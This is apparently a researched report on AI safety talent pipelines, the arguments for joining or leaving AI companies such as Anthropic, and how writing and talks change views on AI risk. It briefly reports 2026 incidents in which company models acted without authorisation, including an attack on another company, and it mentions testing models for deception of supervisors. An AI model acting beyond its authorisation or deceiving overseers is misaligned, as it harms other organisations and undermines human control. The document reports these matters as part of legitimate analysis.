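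MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. It reports in its summary that between 50% and more than 80% of them, depending on the cohort, worked at an AI safety organisation, but gives 83% to 100% in its table. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper limit on its impact. When asked what had helped them, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Some of the benefit may therefore come from helping one candidate get a job ahead of another, which helps the candidate more than it helps the field.

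### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect count of alumni working in the field wouldn't show how many careers a programme had changed. MATS picks people who are already good at research and want to work on AI safety, and many of them would have entered the field without it. If 60% of its fellows would have done so anyway and 80% did, the programme changed the outcome for only 20%.

BlueDot received 450 applications for the AI alignment course it ran in 2022 and admitted 342 people, 18 of whom were already working on AI safety. To estimate how many changed careers, it looked them up online and surveyed them two years later. It counted 123 who were working on AI safety more or less full-time, which is 36% of those admitted and 105 more than at the start. But 85 of the 105 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot believed that most of the other 20 wouldn't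 have been working on AI safety without the course.

By BlueDot's own estimate, its course changed the direction of at most 6% of the people who took it, although it may have helped others to find work sooner. The course cost £440 a student, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 people in that 6%. That could be a good price for a foundation that wants more AI safety workers, but the 6% matters more to a person who enrols in the hope of a new career. The estimate may also be too high, because BlueDot was judging its own course and because ChatGPT was released during the period, which sent many people into the field who had never taken a course.

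A comparison group would give a better answer, and MATS could already form one from its applicants. In 2026 its mentors ranked 189 applicants; 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The lowest-ranked applicants who received offers were probably very similar to the highest-ranked ones on the waiting list. If MATS checked on these borderline applicants in two years and found that 80% of those who became fellows and 65% of those who stayed on the waiting list were working in AI safety, the 15-point difference would be a fair estimate of how much a place raises a borderline applicant's chance of working in the field.

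### 80,000 Hours as an adviser

80,000 Hours gives free one-to-one career advice, runs the job board, and searches for candidates on behalf of employers. Applications for the advice have grown much faster than the number of calls it holds. In 2020 it received 909 applications and held 284 calls, according to its review of its work up to mid-2025. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, about one call for every seven applications. It has since raised its standard for accepting people.

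Users rated 80,000 Hours' advice calls an average of 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness in 2024. That shows they liked the advice, but people can value a conversation that changes nothing, and users who disliked it may not have rated it. 80,000 Hours also tries to estimate how many careers it has changed for the better, but says it doesn't put much weight on those estimates because it is hard to know who would have changed anyway and how many people failed to reply.

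Its headhunting service has better evidence, because staff ask whether the employer would have found the candidate without them. Between 2023 and mid-2025, they carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 hires in which the search had made some difference. That is about one known hire for every 20 searches, though some recent searches may still lead to one. In 15 cases from 2025, the employer hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and whom it hadn't been considering, for a job that would otherwise probably have stayed empty.

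Some errors make results look worse. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, including volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs, and thought the true number could be up to three times as high. In its *Half-year update*, covering late 2025, it reported 181 more placements after surveying 91 organisations. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, the board had supplied about a fifth of the best candidates, but employers were also getting more weak applications from it than the year before. These counts miss some people who found work through the board and include some who would have found the same job elsewhere.

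### Whether people or jobs are scarce

Organisations that recruit for AI safety say the field needs many more people. BlueDot Impact has argued that it must grow from about 2,000 full-time workers to 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. But applicants face strong competition. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and MATS rejects about 16 people for every one it accepts.

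Both could be right if the people who apply aren't the people employers need. MATS's interviewees said that the main shortage in technical work was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so even an organisation with money to spend can't hire many. It looks for people who need almost no supervision and relies heavily on references from researchers it trusts, because a bad hire could take up months of a supervisor's time. A programme that trains another hundred junior researchers therefore increases the number of applicants, but not the number of supervisors, for at least several years.

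Organisers expected research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, while programmes for managers, organisers and other generalists would train about 300. The field has only a few thousand workers, so it would have to grow enormously to employ all those researchers. Employers say that an opening outside research can attract hundreds of applicants, with five or fewer meeting the basic requirements. MATS and the people it interviewed have a stake in this, since MATS trains researchers and wants to continue, but claiming that the field is short of supervisors rather than trainees doesn't obviously serve its interests.

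Many experienced people from other professions have tried to move into AI work. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 professionals who were making a serious effort to do so. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours, for a job managing a small team. Seven no longer felt able to keep trying. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for AI work, although policy employers say they are short of people who have worked in government. Most of the 18 had come forward after reading an article about hiring problems, so the group probably includes more frustrated people than a random sample would.

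*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, published in August 2026, argues that the fellowships suit recent graduates but deter established professionals, who would have to resign and take a large pay cut for three months' work with no job guaranteed at the end. It recommends inviting people with strong records to a short workshop, then paying for their move and helping them find a job. One reader defended the obstacles to joining a fellowship because they keep out people who aren't committed, but conceded that some very committed people have families to support. Nobody seems to have measured whether the people who get past the obstacles do better work.

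Employers have a reason to be cautious about hiring people who don't share the field's values or understand its strategy. A former head of a small AI safety group, commenting on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, argued that such a person may be a good accountant but will be hard to promote, and that another organisation might later hire them for a job they would do badly. The argument is stronger for senior posts than for the many jobs in which a person could learn what they need in a few months. It also assumes that employers can distinguish people who share their values from people who only use the same vocabulary, which they may not be able to do.

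Selectors make mistakes. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that staff looked up a few of the people they had rejected for a course and concluded that they should probably have accepted them. Mistakes are more likely when there are thousands of applications to read. In 2026, MATS used AI software to screen and grade applications, and rejected 1,399 of its 2,203 applicants before any mentor had considered them. Rejection at that stage partly reflects how an application compared with the others, and is weak evidence about whether the person could do the work.

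People from unlikely backgrounds do find work in AI safety. BlueDot Stories' *AI Safety Needs More Generalists* describes how David Conrad, who ran a chain of luxury pet resorts in Australia and had no technical background, came to help train people for AI policy work in Europe. BlueDot chose his story because it ended well, and nobody publishes a list of people who tried the same thing and went back to their old jobs.

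On this evidence, there are too few jobs for junior researchers and too few candidates for posts that need both experience and knowledge of the field. Someone like Helen has the experience, and her 100 hours of tests would give her some of the knowledge, but she would still need someone employers trust to vouch for her. The project is the item on her list most likely to get her such a reference, if she does it with someone who already works in the field.

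## Should someone worried about AI work for a company that builds it?

Some of the people who build advanced AI think it could kill everyone. Joe Carlsmith put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and joined Anthropic in November 2025. Jacob Coxon took the danger just as seriously and left Anthropic ten months later. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI pursue the aims people intend, said publicly that Coxon was right, and kept his job. They disagree more about what a worried person can do inside the company than about the size of the risk.

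### The case for joining

Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where he led research on how advanced AI might change the world. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained that his new job was to help write the document that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should behave. His argument needs four premises:

1. AI companies will go on building more capable systems whether or not he joins one.
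2. A better document would reduce the risk.
3. He would do more good in this job than in any other, after allowing for who else might have taken it.
4. That good outweighs whatever he adds to Anthropic's speed and reputation.

Carlsmith had doubts about most of these premises. One objection to the second is that the hard part is getting an AI to follow any instructions, so their wording hardly matters. He gave this some weight, but replied that even an obedient AI could cause a catastrophe if its instructions had a flaw nobody had foreseen, just as King Midas didn't foresee the harm in wishing for everything he touched to turn to gold. He was also unsure whether he could do more good elsewhere.

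On the fourth premise, Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but was less sure of this than he would have liked. It seemed to him that the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic, but he noted that a fair comparison also has to include what its staff would do instead, which for some might be safety work elsewhere. He also argued that a job can be worth doing even at a company that does harm overall. An employee normally strengthens whatever the company is doing, but someone who works on safety may push in a different direction.

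He had fewer answers to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He accepted that this was a real problem and that he was adding to it. He had also worried about losing his freedom to speak. He and the company agreed that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and he said he would treat any serious loss of that freedom as a strong reason to leave.

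One reader thought Carlsmith's essay made a complete argument against working at Anthropic but somehow reached the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith wrote that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But someone can want an activity banned and still think that careful people should take part in it until the ban comes. Whether they should depends on what they achieve, and Carlsmith wrote the essay before he started the job, so it can't show what he achieved there.

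### The case for leaving

Coxon is 27 and worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, whereas Carlsmith's was to make one behave well. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon left the industry altogether. He claimed that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure of the race, not that it was fake. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first".

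Coxon argues that the companies are racing to build something they can't control, that the race will defeat their efforts to be careful, and that anyone who works on the models contributes to the race. The second premise is the least certain. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to do so. He had been there for only four months, so this was more a prediction than an observation.

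Joe Benton had more experience of the safety work itself. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August, shortly before Coxon resigned, and planned to join METR, which had supplied two of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition makes every company spend too little on safety. Companies that agreed to slow down together could also face antitrust liability. He thought governments could solve both problems, but would lack the political will as long as nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them. In his view, independent evaluators can show governments what is happening.

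This argument requires only that safety work inside companies be less useful than outside checks. Its weak point is that METR can examine only what a company lets it see. Benton accepts this, so he also wants companies to disclose more about the pace of progress, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessment.

In his open letter of October 2026, Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons to continue" working at the companies, chiefly that their staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, partly because their employers' main goal was to make the next model easier to release. He told people who truly put safety first to leave, and said that organisations such as his own LawZero needed them. He would like to hire some of these people, which doesn't make him wrong, but LawZero's approach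 is also unproven. A researcher who moves there gives up a chance to influence the leading models now in the hope that a different kind of AI will work later.

### Who would take the job instead

The most common argument for staying is that a worried person who leaves will be replaced by someone less careful. Benton wrote that many safety researchers he knew felt trapped between this concern and the risk of taking part in enormous harm if they stayed.

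Suppose a safety researcher would catch ten serious faults a year in her company's models. If she left, an equally worried but less experienced replacement would catch eight, and one who didn't much care would catch four. At an outside evaluator, she would catch five faults a year that nobody else would have found. She should leave if the worried person would replace her, because the company would miss two more faults a year while the evaluator would catch five more. But if the indifferent person would replace her, the company would miss six more, so she should stay.

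The evidence on which kind of replacement is more likely is mixed. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, describes reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was worried that new recruits weren't joining for its mission, which suggests that whoever replaced a departing employee would care less. But research fellowships such as MATS turn away most of their applicants, so a company that wants a worried junior safety researcher can probably find one. A senior researcher who can supervise others would be much harder to replace.

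The replacement argument is much weaker for jobs like Coxon's. A worried engineer who trains larger models the same way everyone else does contributes nothing that an unworried engineer wouldn't. The engineer can honestly use the argument only if they can name something they do differently, such as reporting faults that others would ignore or refusing to skip a test.

All of this concerns one person leaving alone, but Coxon and Bengio were both appealing to many people at once, and a company can't easily replace hundreds of experienced researchers in a year. About one in ten Anthropic staff signed the July letter on slowing AI development. If they all resigned, they could slow the company considerably, but they would also leave its decisions to the colleagues who hadn't signed, and competitors that lost nobody would move ahead. A mass departure would do the most good if it happened at several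 companies together or persuaded a government to act.

### Whether safety work slows the race

Bengio is right that safety work can make a model easier to release. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he resigned in February 2026. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, his work included research on chatbots' tendency to flatter their users and defences against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Customers prefer a chatbot that doesn't mislead them, so research on flattery improves the product. The defences against bioterrorism protect the public, but they also let a company release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

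That trade is sometimes acceptable. If a rival would soon release an equally capable model without such defences, the public is better off if the safer model exists and the rival copies its methods. If nobody else is close, the defences may only make the danger arrive sooner.

Other safety work could slow a company down. A researcher who tests whether a model deceives its supervisors may find a reason not to release it, and if the company publishes the result, legislators and competitors can use it too. Carlsmith lists publishing evidence of frightening behaviour and supporting regulation among the useful things that AI companies are unusually well placed to do. A safety researcher can judge a job by asking what result would lead the company to delay a model, and whether it has ever delayed one. If no result would, the work won't slow the race, though it may still prevent some accidents.

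Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability don't conflict, because more capable models mostly follow their users' intentions better. But Nolan notes that when such a model departs from those intentions, the consequences can be worse.

### Whether insiders change what companies do

The nearest thing to a documented case of staff influence came in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Staff concern, including the July letter, was part of the reason, according to Nolan. The incidents alone might have prompted the pause, since one was an attack on another company. The pause was also limited, as OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released on 28 August, even though its chief scientist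 had signed the letter.

The best evidence that staff have little influence over expensive decisions is that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. These were part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will slow development or strengthen safeguards. At the time, Anthropic employed an unusual number of people who worried about catastrophe. Some of them may have agreed with the change, since a pause by one company could hand the lead to another. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, had reasoned similarly in an interview when asked at what point he would stop. He said that if he couldn't tell whether a powerful AI was dangerous, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish, such as persuading governments to regulate.

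Outsiders have had a clearer success, though on an issue where it was easier for the company to give in. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited how well the model could help with AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company abandoned the policy a day later, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Many of these critics were potential customers, and giving in to them didn't require the company to delay anything.

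Insiders may succeed more often than the public can tell, because a company rarely announces that its own staff talked it out of something. In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, one Anthropic employee mentioned arguing internally for things that would hurt the company commercially, but didn't say how often this worked. Carlsmith distrusted plans that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business, and he wished he were more confident that it would leave the AI race if that became the right choice.

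### Pay and shares

An employee who owns shares loses money if the company delays a profitable model for safety. Another participant in the discussion estimated that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, and Carlsmith wrote that shares make up a large part of staff pay. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares, he agreed that they created a conflict of interest. He decided to take them for now because of what he could donate and because the money would give him security, freedom and the means to help his family, and he said he would keep the decision under review.

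The employee who had argued for costly measures thought that owning shares had very little effect on their own judgement, and that a high-status job and the opinions of colleagues had much more. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Nobody seems to have measured the effect at an AI company. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that its more senior employees tend to be more worried. Senior staff usually own the most shares, so if he is right, money doesn't stop people from believing in the danger, though it could still affect what they are prepared to do about it.

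Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict. The employee said Anthropic added three dollars for each dollar that early staff donated, on up to half of their shares. Someone who donated shares worth $500,000 could send $2 million to charity. If the share price halved because the company paused, the charity would get $1 million less, and a generous employee might care about that more than a selfish one would about their own loss. Carlsmith mentioned that companies could instead pay safety staff the same amount in cash instead of shares, which is a better remedy. Paying them less overall would drive away good researchers who want both to work on safety and to be well paid.

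Critics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their own value. It is hard to accuse Coxon of this because he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reply to the critics in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that they had spoken to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened.

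### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that builds better AI while racing to build such AI first. They call it "not a safe AI company" and object to its use of "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The sale still raised more than $81 billion.

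Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signatories include safety researchers, critics who care more about present harms, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They can't all want the same thing from Anthropic, but their breadth makes them harder to dismiss as one faction.

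Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to the statement, though it had already answered some similar criticism. In October someone leaked a draft law that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's dealings with the federal government. Cimino said the draft put into legal language what Anthropic had been proposing for months, and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz thought the draft would have overridden so many state laws that passing it might have been no better than passing nothing.

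Someone could sign the statement and still think Carlsmith should stay, because it doesn't ask anyone to resign and its introduction accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing too. The statement is most relevant to the fourth premise of his argument, because every respected safety researcher who joins the company makes its claim to be careful more believable. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic, but most investors have probably never read them.

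### What public resignations have achieved

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million for Sharma's. Both had been more senior than Coxon. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was mostly timing, because the public had already turned against data centres by September 2026. He also points out that people often repeat a claim because others are repeating it, so the number of views isn't evidence that the claim is true.

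*'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that the post attracted attention after Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic, endorsed it. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He later added that, according to the company's own risk report, present models are unlikely to seize that kind of power. His endorsement is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak frankly without resigning.

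Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the same period. Three weeks after the post, six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, according to *AISN #83*. It isn't clear that Coxon influenced this agreement, since the companies and the government had been discussing voluntary reviews of new models in August.

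Anthropic immediately defended its record. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company pointed to its testing for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy.

Public opinion polls taken later in September gave almost the same results as those taken before the post. No one seems to have counted how many people left AI companies because of Coxon or Bengio. Benton had already left, although Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his reasons sooner. So far, famous resignations have drawn attention for a few weeks, but there is little evidence that they change what companies build.

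### When each choice makes sense

Joining or staying makes most sense for someone who thinks the AI race will continue anyway and that the companies' methods, applied with enough care, could make AI safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz suggests that people's opinion of the company depends largely on whether they think those methods could work. If the technical problem is much harder than Anthropic expects, being the most careful company in the race won't be enough. The person also needs a job where they would do something their replacement wouldn't. A senior safety researcher can often find one, but an engineer who only makes models more capable usually can't.

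Leaving makes most sense for someone who thinks only governments or public pressure can slow the race, and who has somewhere useful to go. Benton's move fits this description better than Coxon's because he had found a job that used what he knew. Coxon's decision is easier to defend as a refusal to take part in something he thought was wrong. That reason doesn't depend on the company noticing his absence, and it is a good one for anyone who believes their daily work adds to a serious risk of killing everyone. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny doesn't need to leave on these grounds, though they may have others.

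Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the November statement, isn't sure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. For an employee, that could mean publicly supporting limits on the whole industry or pressing managers to let outside evaluators in.

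A person who joins should also decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell a friend outside the company. This is easier to do before their shares are worth a lot of money and most of their friends are colleagues. Carlsmith named a few conditions, but when readers asked what would have to happen for Anthropic to drop out of the AI race, he didn't give a specific answer in the essay.

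## Can blogging and other public writing change what people work on?

Nobody knows how many readers of Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic changed what they work on. The effect of older writing about AI risk is easier to judge, because readers have had time to act on it and researchers have asked some of them what influenced them.

Writing can introduce people to a problem they hadn't heard of. It can also make a strange idea respectable, so that a civil servant can raise it in a meeting without looking foolish. It can draw readers into a community where they hear about jobs and grants, and it can commit the writer to a position, since someone who has published an essay about a danger will find it awkward to ignore later. A survey can identify people who learned about AI risk from a book, but it will mostly miss the civil servant, who may never have read the book that made the subject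 acceptable.

### From Overcoming Bias to the bestseller lists

In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily in 2007 and 2008, and in 2009 his essays moved to LessWrong, a site where readers could publish too. Much of this writing was about clear thinking rather than AI, as was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction he began in 2010. The essays and the story attracted people who enjoyed arguments and then introduced them to his worries about AI.

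One early reader was Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped to build Skype. He came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, arranged to meet him, and has since put much of his time and money into reducing existential risk. He helped to found two research and advocacy organisations and became the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he could also pay for other readers of the blog to work on the problem.

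Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than Yudkowsky's earlier writing to make concern about AI respectable. It made many of the same arguments, but Bostrom was an Oxford professor and a university press published the book. It became a bestseller, and Bill Gates recommended it. A few months later Tim Urban explained its main ideas, with stick figures, on his popular blog Wait But Why. In 2021 Karnofsky started a blog called Cold Takes, where he argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He had once been a sceptic, and he wrote for readers who distrust large claims.

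The next three works appeared after ChatGPT's release. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of the next few years with two endings, in one of which everyone dies. Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the *New York Times* bestseller list that September. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) lists all three among the popular recent works on AI safety, but nobody seems to have counted the people who changed jobs because of them.

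Some writers have changed what they write about. Andy Revkin covered climate change for the *New York Times* for many years and now writes a newsletter called Sustain What. In *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Revkin (2026) reproduced Coxon's resignation note and told readers they needed to "dig in on this" whether their main concern was the climate, politics or something else. He listed runaway AI alongside global warming, the loss of species and the decline of representative government, and said this was why he had spent "ever more time" on AI.

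Revkin doesn't say which book or article first interested him in AI, and he was covering it before Coxon resigned. So his newsletter is better evidence that a writer can change direction than that someone else's writing caused the change. He can also reach people who trust him on the climate and would not read LessWrong, but nobody has measured whether reading him changes what they do.

### People who credit something they read

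Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that pays for recruitment and training, asked several people in the field how they got there. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning with AI safety in mind, started research in 2022 with the help of a grant, and in 2023 founded Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. But when Bergal asked what had mattered most, Hobbhahn mentioned the grants, the MATS fellowship and people who were already thinking about AI safety, but not the book.

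Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at 14 and found LessWrong through it. At university he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague". A careers call with 80,000 Hours and introductions to people in the field made it seem like a real job, and a year of internships convinced him to work in it. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard. He gives most of the credit to a student group whose members kept pushing him to apply for things.

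Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, gives a book more credit than any of them. He says *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on it immediately, but he ranks it second, behind his university's effective altruism group.

In each of these cases, reading came early and contact with other people came later, usually with an invitation, some money or a place to work. *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, a note on Issa Rice's wiki, is a complaint about the many readers who accept the argument and never act on it. These cases suggest that such readers may need a colleague rather than more reading. Nanda has written that he gets much of his motivation from intellectual satisfaction and from spending time with people who make the work feel worthwhile and high-status.

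Bergal acknowledges having cherry-picked these people, and all of them stayed in the field.

### How much credit surveys give to writing

Larger surveys have had similar results. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy asked 217 people, most of whom worked on humanity's long-term future or were interested in doing so, what had made their careers more useful (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*). Writing received 20–30% of the credit they gave to the 34 organisations, groups and bodies of writing that the survey asked about. On one measure that also counted conversations with particular people, writing received about 15% of the credit and those conversations about 30%.

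Respondents still gave the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer as much credit as whole organisations. But they were also more likely to report bad effects from writing and organisations connected with LessWrong's style of thinking than from others.

In the same survey, Open Philanthropy asked people how they had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, including existential risk. The most common answer was a friend, partner or relative, and another person was involved in 36% of first encounters. The blog Wait But Why introduced a surprising number of people, half as many as Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge to give away part of their income. The typical respondent was 20 at the time, and the median year was 2015, five years before the survey. If readers of *AI 2027* take as long to change what they work on, it's too early to see most of its effect.

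In 2023 Bergal's team ran a similar survey, asking 329 people to name the four biggest influences on their current path without giving them a list to choose from. The table shows selected answers.

| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 4% |
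| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 4% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |
| Cold Takes | 2% |

The six named authors and Cold Takes together received 106 mentions, so at most 32% of respondents named any of them. The true figure for writing could be higher, because 80,000 Hours publishes many articles as well as giving advice, and because some people joined a university group after reading something. Cold Takes had also been running for only about two years.

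Both surveys are biased towards the programmes at the top of the table. Bergal's team found some respondents through organisations that it funds, and people who knew who was asking may have thought of those organisations first. Thirty-seven people named Yudkowsky's writing, but neither survey counted readers who did nothing, so it is unclear whether that is an extraordinary result from a thousand readers or a modest one from a million.

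### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what people thought before and after.

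About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

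How far people moved depended on how much they said they already knew. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
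| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers plausibly moved most because they had the most to learn. But the organisers asked about earlier exposure only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might well decide that they hadn't known much before, which would produce some of the same pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people.

The survey had no control group, so it can't show whether answers changed because of the arguments or because people spent an hour in a room with a persuasive author and then answered the same questions again. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also one of the two people who reported the results. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

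The audience was unusual. More than half put the risk at 40% or higher before Soares spoke, whereas the median answer to a similar question among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. Most of the audience also already agreed that the problem was a global priority. The survey had no question about whether people planned to act, so it can't show whether a talk changes what people work on.

### Experiments on readers

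Short articles can produce similar changes of opinion. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of people who read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. *AI X-risk in the News* found that an article in *The Economist* and a Fox News video each raised people's average estimate of the risk of extinction by about eight points. Two other items, from *Time* and Fox News, raised it by about four. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes the usual design, in which everyone answers questions, reads or watches the same thing, and then answers them again. Like the Harvard survey, this design has no comparison group, and people can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find.

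Changes look smaller when researchers assign people to different readings at random. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction had only a small effect on opinion. In Field's experiment with AI experts, a passage from *Situational Awareness* changed their opinions about as little as an ordinary news article did. The experts found a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell the most convincing, but it didn't clearly change their opinions either.

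The most careful recent experiments were about other risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans spend a few minutes writing a story about their own lives after a disaster or policy change. An AI system suggested details based on their circumstances. In one experiment, the story was about cuts to research training delaying their appointment with a medical specialist, and in the other it was about a cyberattack disabling satellites. Some participants instead read a professionally written story about the same subject, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

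A personal story made both risks feel much closer. It had a large effect on opinions about protecting satellites, enough to put the average person above about 70% of those who read the professional story. Its effect on support for science funding was small, and indistinguishable from chance when compared with irrelevant writing. People who knew little about the subject tended to change their views more, as they had at Harvard.

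The professionally written stories are closer to what a blogger produces, and they did badly. Subtracting one comparison from the other suggests that people who read the satellite story were only slightly more supportive than people who had written about celebrities, and that those who read the medical research story were no more supportive. This is a rough calculation, since Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't set out to test it, but it should lower hopes for what a single moving article can do.

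Groups that campaign on AI run their own message tests. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups from July and August, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages as they heard them. The argument for safety rules that worked with everyone covered present problems such as jobs and harm to children first, then the attack on Hugging Face, then future catastrophe. That fits with Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that extinction was the weakest theme. But both studies were designed to find messages that win public support for regulation, which may not be the messages that get an engineer to leave a job.

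### What AI researchers like to read

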